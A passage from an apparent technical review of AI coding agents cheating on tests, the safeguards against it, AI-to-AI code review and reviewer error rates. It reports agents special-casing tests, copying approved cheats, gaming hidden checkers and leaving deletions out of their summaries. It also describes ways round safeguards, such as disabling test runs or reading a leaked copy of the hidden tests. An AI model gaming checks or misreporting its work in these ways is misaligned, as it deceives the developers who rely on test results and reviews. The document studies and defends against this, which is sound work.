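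Most agents still copied the cheat when the record merely labelled it as rejected, and 34% cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The behaviour also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where the share of agents that cheated was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Daine Mawer, a software engineer, tried and failed to reproduce the effect in an ordinary codebase. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes 200 runs of Claude Code on a small library that adds value-added tax to prices. Two tests implied a rate of 15%, but a third expected a price of 100 to become 116. An agent that left the tests alone could pass all three only by special-casing that price. In some versions, the codebase already contained a similar special case, with a note that a reviewer had approved it. No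 agent special-cased the price in any run.

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Vaid's experiments | Mawer's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Example of cheating | A teammate's submission in a shared record | An approved special case in the code or its history |
| Definition of success | In the first-round test, agents learned that work passing the visible tests is accepted | In one set-up, agents had to get the tests passing and commit the code, while the README gave the tax rate as 15% |
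| Models | Six frontier models | Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| Working arrangement | Agents that could see one another's work | One agent in a fresh copy of the code |

Mawer thinks the acceptance rule matters most. In Vaid's first round, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work, after learning that passing the visible tests was enough. Mawer's explanation is plausible, but one of Mawer's prompts also told the agent to get the tests passing, and no agent cheated. The written tax rate may have helped by making the third test look like a mistake. Yet the ImpossibleBench tests also contradict a written specification, and other models gamed most of those. The choice of models might therefore explain part of the difference, and so might the way an agent comes across the example. Running both set-ups with the same models would help separate these explanations.

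Mawer found no copying in the 80 runs that still had the old shortcut in the code. That rules out anything like 94% under his conditions, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The agents didn't remove the shortcut in any of those runs, either. The task didn't call for it, so they may have just stayed within their instructions. But an approved shortcut can stay in a codebase for a long time if everyone who works on it does the same.

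### What each safeguard can establish

Blocking changes to the test files prevents an agent from deleting or weakening the tests. The agent can still write code that handles only the tested cases, so a pass doesn't show that the code works in general. The block also has to cover the settings that determine which tests run, because otherwise the agent could stop a test from running without editing it.

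Locking the tests prevents an agent from fixing faulty ones. In the TDD-Agent experiments, the largest gain came from letting models correct their own tests. An agent that can't edit Mawer's contradictory tests has no honest way to pass them, so it needs a way to report the conflict and stop. It could do this with a tool for handing blocked tasks to a person, like the one Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested.

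**Hidden tests** work well against a special case written in place of general behaviour. If an agent made `parse_price` return 1,250 only for the exact text `1.250,00`, a hidden test with `2.300,00` would fail. Hidden tests can miss a special case that adds one wrong answer to otherwise correct code. If an agent special-cased the price of 100 in Mawer's library, the code would still calculate the tax correctly on every other price, so only a hidden test on 100, with the right answer of 115, would reveal the fault.

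Agents can game tests even when the tests are hidden. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 benchmark tasks in which three models were told to look for shortcuts but couldn't see the checker's source code. They found ways to pass 409 of the tasks (22%) without solving them. Because the models were told to look for shortcuts, the audit doesn't measure how often agents try this on their own. The planted folder in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench illustrates a simpler risk, which is that someone leaves a copy of the hidden tests where the agent can read it.

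**Review of changes to tests.** A deleted test or a loosened assertion is visible in the patch. Transluce's example would have been easy to catch by comparing lists of the tests before and after the change. A program can make those lists, but a reviewer still has to judge whether each edit reflects a new requirement or hides a failure. That requires the original request, because the agent's summary may leave out the deletion. The reviewer also has to read the program's code, because a special case written there to pass the tests wouldn't appear in the test files.

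Rejecting a gamed patch keeps it out of the product, but when several agents share a record, other agents may still see the patch and copy it. Vaid's results suggest keeping rejected code out of what later agents read, and Mawer recommends removing old approved shortcuts.

**Independent records of test runs and approvals.** None of these three safeguards shows whether the agent's report is true. To check it, the team can run the tests outside the agent's control and take approvals from the review system rather than from the agent's summary. This exposes a false claim that the tests passed or that a reviewer approved the change. Omissions are harder to find. If an agent skips part of a task because a file is missing, every test that ran may have passed, and only the log of its actions may show that the file was missing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that pass/fail results can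 hide both shortcuts and harmful actions.

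## How one model reviews another's code

Every test for `parse_price` passed because none contained an American price. A reviewer model reads the code itself, so it can notice a problem that no test covers.

### One pass through the loop

Google added a review loop to its coding agent, Jules, in August 2025. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic that reads the finished patch and its description in a single pass. The critic flags problems, such as a required field that the new code silently drops, but doesn't edit the code. Jules then revises the patch, and the critic can check it again. The user receives the code once the critic finds nothing more to flag. The first version of the critic could not run code or use other tools.

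The reviewing model first receives the patch and usually the request that prompted it. Many reviewers can also search the rest of the codebase, and Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found that this works much better than showing them only the changed lines.

The reviewer then returns its findings in a fixed format. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* has the model produce structured data, which a script turns into comments on particular lines. In the project that *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026) describes, each finding had to include the problem, a concrete failure scenario and a proposed correction. For `parse_price`, a review might look like this:

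| Part of the review | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Needs changes |
| Cited line | `if "," in text:` |
| Problem | The code treats every comma as a decimal comma |
| Failure scenario | An American supplier's `1,250.00` becomes 1.25 |
| Proposed correction | Let the calling code say which decimal mark the supplier uses |

The failure scenario is especially useful because the writer can turn it into a test, which shows whether the problem is real. The writer then makes the edit:

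```python
def parse_price(text, decimal="."):
    thousands = "," if decimal == "." else "."
    return float(text.replace(thousands, "").replace(decimal, "."))
```

This version converts `1,250.00` correctly. But the import code in another file still calls `parse_price(text)` for every supplier, so the German price `1.250,00` now becomes 1.25. If the writer has also updated the German test to pass `decimal=","`, all the tests succeed. A second review can catch the mistake, but only if the reviewer looks at the code that calls the function. In the research-software project, a second review after the first round of corrections found more problems in the data processing and the user interface.

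Even when only the writer can edit the code, a review can still lead it to make bad edits. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, a comparison of writer and reviewer pairs, found that a helpful review leads the writer to fix a small flaw in a sound draft, while a harmful one leads it to rewrite working code into code that fails, which is a reviewer-caused failure.

The loop can stop when the reviewer has no more findings, as in Jules, or after a fixed number of rounds. Limiting the rounds is useful because a reviewer can nearly always find something else to mention. Some products leave final approval to a person. The reviewer described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* comments on a pull request but cannot approve it.

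### Choices in setting up a reviewer

A model can review code in the conversation that produced it or in a new one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and then rate whether the patches were correct. They measured how often a patch that passed the tests got a higher rating than one that failed, where 1 means always and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 when the model saw its patch in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, mainly because the model overrated its incorrect patches.

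Telling a model that it had written the code did not cause this bias. OpenAI's review prompt describes the patch as the work of "another engineer", but Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that reviewing the code in a new conversation matters more than this wording.

A fresh session has a less certain effect on how many errors a reviewer finds. For *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly below the fresh one. Song had first reported that a fresh session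 also had a clear advantage over a single review in the original session, but the advantage disappeared when one run with unverifiable records was excluded. A fresh session is still a sensible default because it takes little effort, and the evidence for it is stronger when the reviewer has to approve or reject a patch.

Starting a new session gives the reviewer only one kind of independence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) treats context, repeated reviews, role and choice of model as separate factors, because the model that wrote the code can still overlook the same kinds of errors when it reviews that code in a new session.

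Reviewers can also be allowed to run the code, but they seldom do so. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models access to working copies of open-source projects. The models spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running code. In one task from Selenium, a browser-testing tool, a code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behaviour. The code did something else, but every model accepted it. Running the code can expose this kind of mismatch. On a task from the video downloader yt-dlp, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on a sample of them. It found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.

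A team can also use several reviewers. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a system in which agents search in parallel for different kinds of problem, and each finding is then checked against how the code behaves to filter out false alarms. Yang and colleagues compared several such arrangements on 1,000 pull requests, each containing a bug that people had found either before or after merging. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol's first five findings included the bug. The cost per review is the average for the two groups of bugs.

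| Set-up | Bugs found before merging | Bugs found after merging | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, standard prompt | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.8 |
| One reviewer, asked for comprehensive findings | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.6 |
| Second agent improves the first review | 67.1% | 52.0% | $3.6 |
| Three reviews combined | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.3 |
| Five reviews combined | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.8 |
| Coordinator with sub-agents | 61.9% | 55.0% | $6.4 |

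Asking one reviewer to be more comprehensive worked about as well as combining five reviews, at a sixth of the cost. The standard prompt told the model to report only important problems, so it probably left out some real bugs. But the benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so it can't show how many of the extra findings wasted a developer's time. The comprehensive prompt made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5, which already reported about twice as many findings as GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard prompt.

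The reviewer's instructions can be neutral or tell it to look for faults. Here, "adversarial" review means the second kind, although the reviewer and the writer have the same goal. A reviewer told to look for faults may report some that don't exist. Even asking a reviewer to explain its verdict can make it stricter. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), this more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections on one benchmark.

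*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes one way to limit what a reviewer reports. In a system at the Japanese company GA technologies, the reviewer must answer yes to three questions before it reports an issue. Could the issue cause a fault or create future maintenance work? Does it affect other people who write similar code? Would the reasons for raising it persuade the developer? The second question suits a company that wants to turn its reviews into general rules, but it could also filter out a serious bug that occurs only once.

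### Self-critique, voting and debate

Adversarial review is easily confused with self-critique and voting, which also use extra model calls. In self-critique, the model that wrote an answer also criticises and revises it, as in Self-Refine. In voting, several agents answer the same question independently, and the most common answer is chosen. Voting works well for numerical answers but is harder to use for code, because two correct patches rarely look the same.

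*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) defines a version of debate in which every agent gives an answer, reads all the others' answers and revises its own. After several rounds, the agents vote. An adversarial reviewer has a narrower job because it only has to find a fault in the program it receives, not propose a competing one.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that discussion alone helps. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models an agent's belief as a set of counts, which the agent updates whenever it sees another agent's answer. Suppose an agent has a count of 6 for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 60%. It then sees an answer from a similar agent, which is correct with probability 60%. A correct answer raises its belief to 7/11 and a wrong one lowers it to 6/11. The average is

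0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

so the exchange leaves the agent's expected accuracy unchanged. Individual agents may move towards or away from the truth, but on average the debate gains nothing over the original vote.

The result depends on the agents being alike and learning only from one another's answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises a competing analysis in which debate can beat the first vote under different assumptions. A code reviewer can also support its opinion by citing code, such as the line that treats every comma as a decimal comma, so that the writer can check the claim.

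### The Adversarial Review protocol

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) built a review loop with three roles. A main agent writes and edits the code, a reviewer looks for faults in it, and a critic checks whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any.

The protocol has an inner loop and an outer loop. During the inner loop, nobody may change the code. The reviewer writes a review that ends by approving the code or requesting changes. A new copy of the model then acts as critic and either agrees or disagrees with the review. If it disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review, and the exchange continues until the two agree or reach a limit of five rounds. Freezing the code ensures that the reviewer and critic discuss the same version, and it keeps the main agent from acting on a finding that the critic is about to refute.

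The outer loop begins when the review is settled. The main agent edits the code, records the change in a log and sends the new version through a fresh inner loop. The process ends only if the reviewer finds no faults in its first review of a version and the critic agrees immediately.

The protocol sends code back for editing whenever the reviewer and critic need more than one exchange to agree, even if they agree that the code is correct. This can happen when the reviewer reports a bug that doesn't exist and the critic refutes it. Editing the code again gives the agents another chance to find a fault they missed, but it may also break code that worked.

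Qiu and Gill compared the protocol with five simpler or larger set-ups on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, 57 of them hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role. The five-agent system, MARS, has an author, three reviewers that can't see one another's work, and a fourth reviewer that combines their reports. It allows up to two rounds.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
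| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Self-critique | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

The paper's text gives MARS 85%, but 82% fits its other statement that Adversarial Review was five points ahead.

Adding one or two reviewers made no real difference, so teams can't assume that a second review will help. Out of 105 problems, the full protocol solved about ten more than the writer alone and about five more than MARS. The five-problem lead could easily be due to chance. The ten-problem lead is stronger evidence, but it comes from one model on one set of contest problems.

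The comparison also can't show that the critic caused the gain. The main agent edited its program only once in the set-ups with one or two reviewers, but under Adversarial Review it could keep editing until a version passed its first review. A fairer test would give a single reviewer the same number of rounds and a similar computing budget. If that set-up did as well, repeated revision would explain the improvement, and the critic would be unnecessary.

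### When reviewers agree on the wrong answer

The critic made results worse when Qiu and Gill used only the inner loop to review 100 pull requests from SWE-PRBench. They used an F1 score to compare the model's comments with those of human reviewers. Adversarial Review scored 0.457, below a single reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two independent reviewers (0.503).

Two cases suggest why. In the first, the reviewer reported one real bug and a few vague concerns, and the critic accepted them all and added another speculative concern. The judge model found no basis for three of the five resulting comments, and the F1 score for that pull request was 0.250.

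In the second, more serious case, the reviewer approved a patch, but the critic pointed out a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer rejected the objection with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic then switched to agreeing with the reviewer, and the final review left the bug out. MARS, whose first three reviewers never exchange messages, caught the same bug.

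Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning that the reviewers agree but nothing in the code supports their agreement. It is particularly misleading because anyone who sees only the final approval will think that two agents checked the code and found it correct. The protocol makes this more likely because the inner loop normally ends when the agents agree, whichever of them is right.

Debates between models show similar pressure to conform. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that models' tendency to agree with one another can end a debate before they reach the right answer. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), teams of ten identical agents answered difficult mathematics and science questions. Debate was no more accurate than having each agent revise its answer alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the worst case, agents adopted the majority's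 answer 85.5% of the time. These were small models with no assigned roles, so the figures may not apply to current coding agents.

Qiu and Gill's remedy was to change what counts as disagreement. The critic now had to choose one of three verdicts, and each required a particular response:

| Critic's verdict | When the critic uses it | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Every finding is real and nothing is missing | Keep all findings unchanged |
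| Disagreement with evidence | The critic can cite code that contradicts a finding | Revise or drop the finding in light of that code |
| Disagreement from concern | The critic has doubts but no contradicting code | Cite code that confirms the finding and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

The new instructions also required the reviewer to include any bug that the critic had found and the first review had missed. In the second case, this would have kept the bug in the review. It could also let in a bug that doesn't exist, because the critic doesn't have to give evidence for the bugs it adds.

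With these instructions, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest score of the five set-ups. The agents and the order of their exchanges stayed the same, so the wording of the prompts seems to have caused the improvement.

But the researchers devised the remedy after studying failures on this benchmark, then measured it on the same 100 pull requests. Like a patch that an agent revises until it passes the visible tests, the remedy may be fitted to the cases used to develop it, and only new pull requests could show whether it works more generally. The lead over two independent reviewers is also small, at 0.030. The increase in F1 doesn't show how many cases of false consensus the new rules prevented, because F1 measures agreement with human comments.

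### Reviewing changes to real projects

Qiu and Gill also tried Adversarial Review on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. This time they wrote the protocol as instructions and let Claude Code decide how to carry them out. Claude Code solved 75.2% of the tasks with Adversarial Review, 72.6% with similar instructions for MARS, and 71.6% with no review. With Adversarial Review, it solved 18 more tasks than with no review and used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

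This experiment used the original two-verdict protocol, so it did not test the remedy for false consensus. It also added a planning stage. The agent wrote a plan and put it through the review loop before changing the code, then reviewed the patch too. The agent without review and the MARS agent had no planning stage, so some of the gain may have come from planning, which a team could try without adding a critic.

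Two tasks show how the extra discussion can help. In one, the bug was in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, where clearing a chart also erased the settings that hid certain labels. The agent without review and the agent using MARS both tried to restore the settings afterwards, and both patches failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review initially made the same mistake, but the critic noticed it, and the main agent removed the step that erased the settings. Its patch passed and was less than half as long as either of the others.

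One task in astropy, an astronomy library, was to add an option for writing table headers. The agent without review made a small change that passed. During planning under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if someone used a related function for reading tables, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The main agent then added a reading function, removed an existing setting and failed the hidden tests. The reviewer's question was reasonable, and asking for evidence might not have ruled it out, because the concern could have been real but irrelevant to the task. A critic also needs to check whether a finding falls within the request.

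### Review in larger teams

In Adversarial Review, one main agent is responsible for the whole patch. When many agents each write a part, a reviewer can approve every part while nobody checks how the parts work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all Claude agents.

In one task, the team built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. These goals conflicted. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated only those 27, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000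 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

Teams generally sacrificed more safety than a single agent running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, but the gap was only about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues then required each coder to get a reviewer's approval before finishing. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and review by the project manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap on this task or on a second one, in which teams built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation.

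Making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system worked better on the sepsis task. This safety lead could edit any file. In another version, the project manager wrote a safety requirements document before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team across five models, in percentage points.

| Set-up | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
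| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

A safety lead alone made almost no difference to the news recommender, so combining the lead with a document is the safer recommendation. The sepsis transcripts help explain why the lead was useful there. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, and when they did see it missing patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The researchers observed this behaviour but didn't control it, so the figure doesn't prove that the behaviour caused the gap.

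The experiment covered only Claude models, and it measured how agents balanced two conflicting goals rather than how well they found bugs. For teams whose agents review one another's code, it still supports requiring one agent to run the complete program and letting that agent fix the problems it finds, even in files that another agent wrote and a reviewer has approved.

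## How often AI reviewers miss bugs and reject correct code

On short programs, current AI reviewers catch nearly every planted bug and reject only a small share of correct code, but the best reviewer tested on real pull requests missed more than a quarter of known bugs. When most of the code is correct, false alarms can outnumber correctly flagged bugs even if the reviewer rarely makes a mistake.

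### Why the share of buggy code matters

The false-rejection rate is the share of correct programs that a reviewer flags as wrong, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of buggy programs that it passes. A developer whose program is flagged needs to know the reviewer's precision, which is the share of flagged programs that are buggy. Precision depends on both error rates and on the share of all reviewed programs that are buggy.

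*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often six current models accepted buggy programs and rejected correct ones, using short programs in Python and Java. When the models had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs and accepted 0.8% of buggy ones. At these rates, a reviewer that reads 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, would reject 9.9 buggy programs (10 × 0.992) and 5.3 correct ones (90 × 0.059) on average. Its precision, the share of rejected programs that are buggy, would be 9.9 / (9.9 + 5.3), or about 65%.

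In general, if a share *b* of the programs is buggy, *m* is the false-acceptance rate and *r* is the false-rejection rate:

*precision* = *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*r*)

The last column of the table uses the error rates of reviewers that gave only a verdict. These reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of buggy ones.

| Buggy programs per 100 | Buggy programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Precision | Precision, verdict only |
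|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 88% | 92% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% | 75% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15% | 21% |

When one program in 100 is buggy, about six out of seven alarms are false. Catching more bugs would hardly change this, because the reviewer already catches almost all of them. Halving the false-rejection rate would help much more, raising precision from 65% to 79% when 10 programs in 100 are buggy.

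A reviewer's alarms therefore become less reliable as the code improves, even if the reviewer stays the same. A team that runs good tests before its reviewer should expect a larger share of the reviewer's alarms to be false. But coding agents still seem far from producing only one bad patch in 100 on difficult tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed the official tests.

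### Asking for reasons raises false rejections

Jin and Chen reported much higher error rates in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to judge whether each program met its written requirement without running the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for corrected code as well.

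On HumanEval's 164 tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 120 when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to zero. False rejections rose less for other models. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-rejection rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 25.6% to 34.1%.

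Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct code. In 48.2% of these rejections, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13.2% cited a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and 11.7% were based on a misread requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling the models to ignore style would have prevented few of these errors. Asking for a specific failing input seems more promising.

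### Faults in the benchmarks

Farrag repeated the experiment with the same programs and prompts but newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. An audit of the benchmarks found several faults that had affected the scores:

- The MBPP tests contained assertions, but the released code never ran them. Every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, none of the buggy programs passed.
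- The 533 pairs of MBPP programs covered only 91 different tasks, so one wrongly labelled program could count against a reviewer several times.
- Of the 528 distinct buggy programs in MBPP, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation. The prompts had told reviewers to ignore indentation, and 28 of these programs appeared to be correct otherwise.

Some of the programs labeled correct were also wrong. One task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the benchmark's solution returns 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. A reviewer that rejected this program would be right, but its rejection would count as false.

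Farrag first removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, then searched for inputs on which the remaining programs labeled "correct" failed. The search exposed another 79 defective programs. The table shows how the false-rejection rate changed with the models and the labels.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
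| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after the search for defects | 3.7% | 5.9% |

In every row, asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate to between 1.4 and 1.6 times the verdict-only rate. The effect Jin and Chen found therefore holds for newer models, but it adds far fewer false rejections because the verdict-only rate is lower. The newer models probably account for much of the drop between the first two rows, although the model settings and system prompts changed too.

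The 5.9% false-rejection rate may be somewhat too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that reviewers had rejected, so the search corrected rejections wrongly recorded as mistakes more often than approvals wrongly recorded as correct. Farrag also counted 29 programs as defective that fail only at a numeric limit, such as when a whole number becomes too large for Java to store. If a team regards these as correct, the false-rejection rate rises to 8.7%, and precision with 10 buggy programs in 100 falls from 65% to 56%. At the false-rejection rate measured after the audit alone, precision would be 41%.

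Models also varied widely around these averages. After the audit, the false-rejection rate with the fullest prompt ranged from 5.2% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 27.4% for GPT-6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8% of correct code, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The range was even wider in a study of hardware code that Farrag cites. Its 12 current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, though all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. A reviewer that catches nearly every bug can therefore still reject a lot of correct code.

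### What the explanation and the fix are worth

A reviewer's rejection is easier to check if it comes with a reason. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model traced the call `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and showed that the next call would have the same arguments, so the program would never finish. Its fix swapped the arguments in the recursive call, and the corrected program passed its tests.

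When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanation identified the planted fault 99.5% of the time, according to other models acting as judges. Their fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of cases, or 85.1% on the benchmarks with the strictest tests. If 10 out of 100 programs were buggy, a team would get about nine working fixes and two extra false alarms. That is worthwhile if a developer reads the explanations, but a system that uses only the verdict would do better with the shorter prompt.

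The fixes are riskier when the original program was correct. Of 121 such fixes, 28.9% failed the tests or didn't run, so a loop that applied the reviewer's fixes would break some correct programs.

These rates give a rough estimate of what would happen if a review loop applied every proposed fix without testing it. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, the fixes would repair about 9.2 and break about 1.5 correct ones, leaving 2.3 broken. If only one were buggy, they would repair 0.9 and break 1.7, leaving slightly more broken programs than before. The break-even point is about two buggy programs in 100, but it could be anywhere from one to three because the 28.9% comes from a small sample (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 43.7%). Running the tests before accepting an edit would catch many of the bad ones.

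Jin and Chen proposed a filter that checks a rejection by running the original program and the proposed fix on the same inputs. If the two behave identically, or the fix fails where the original works, the filter withdraws the rejection. In Farrag's experiment, the filter reversed 62 of 195 rejections of programs labelled correct, while false acceptances rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. A second review by the same model reversed a smaller share of rejections of programs labelled correct, 28 of 167.

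### Letting reviewers see the code run

Showing reviewers what the code does when it runs should help, because many wrong rejections rest on a claim about what it would do. Farrag ran each program on the examples in its requirement and gave the reviewers the results. This lowered false rejections by 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels. After the search for defects, the drop was only 0.4 points and could have been due to chance. One likely reason for the small effect is that the examples covered few cases. When a reviewer's fix behaved differently from the submitted program, the difference usually appeared on inputs missing from the examples, such as negative numbers or lists with repeated values.

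More complete test results can help much more. In an experiment Farrag cites, five of six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable patches when given official test results, and two of those five judged every patch correctly. But a team reviewing a new feature seldom has such complete tests. In another study Farrag cites, telling two models that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts.

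A reviewer that can run code could, in principle, test any input. Farrag gave Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, permission to run Python while it reviewed 143 correct and 157 buggy HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 26 of the correct ones (18.2%). On the same benchmark, the six reviewers without tools rejected an average of 8.8% of correct programs. These rates use the audited labels, so the 18.2% isn't comparable with the 5.9% above. Some of the 26 rejected programs may also have been defective.

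According to the logs, the agent rarely ran the submitted code, although it could. It ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and then ran only the fix. Running the fix can show that it works, but not that the original program was wrong. To test an objection to `parse_price`, for example, a reviewer would have to run the submitted function on `1,250.00` and compare the result with the supplier's intended price.

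The experiment doesn't show that access to tools caused the false rejections, because the agent also used a different model. GPT-6 Luna, from the same developer, rejected 16.8% of the correct HumanEval programs without any tools.

### From short functions to whole codebases

Short benchmark programs are easier to review than pull requests. The requirement states what the function should do, all the relevant code fits on one screen, and each buggy program has a fault that changes its results. In a pull request, some of the intended behaviour may be unwritten, and the fault may appear only when the new code interacts with an unchanged file, as with the second version of `parse_price`.

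Yang and colleagues measured recall, the share of known bugs that a reviewer finds, on their 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects. They counted a bug as found if it appeared near the top of the reviewer's list of findings. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, the best model they tested.

| Findings counted | Bugs that people found before merging | Bugs that people found after merging |
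|---|---|---|
| First one | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| First three | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| First five | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| First ten | 86.0% | 68.6% |

Across both groups, the first five findings included 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier. A few of the remaining misses may not be reviewer errors, because three of the 40 tasks that the researchers checked by hand had no clear bug that a reviewer could have found.

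The difference from the short programs matters most when a team relies on an approval. Suppose again that 10 of 100 changes are buggy, and that the reviewer wrongly rejects 5.9% of correct changes. If it accepts 0.8% of buggy changes, about one in 1,000 approved changes is buggy. If it accepts 28.1% of them, about 32 in 1,000 are.

Reviewers' odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of the project, a look at other files or a test run. Larger changes and changes that mixed source code with tests and settings lowered the odds. The odds were also about half as high for pull requests that fixed an earlier bug. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers may concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook new faults it introduces.

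Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 pull requests from two private codebases at one large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those codebases were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop. The models' training data may also have included the open-source code, which could have given them an advantage on those projects.

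Models did much worse on Kumar's SWE-PRBench. On a sample of 100 pull requests, none of eight models noticed more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the best on Kumar's benchmark, but in Yang and colleagues' experiment it found only 43.0% of the bugs that people had caught before merging, far fewer than Claude Opus 5. The two benchmarks also measure different things. Human comments include questions and matters of taste, while Yang and colleagues kept only comments about bugs that developers had then fixed.

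Neither recall figure accounts for false alarms. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per pull request, but Yang and colleagues checked them against only one known bug. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) warn that reviewers told to find every hidden problem can produce so many spurious findings that the real ones are hard to spot. Farrag notes that OpenAI had already found a similar problem with CriticGPT, its 2024 critic model: longer critiques can contain more invented faults or put too much emphasis on trivial ones.

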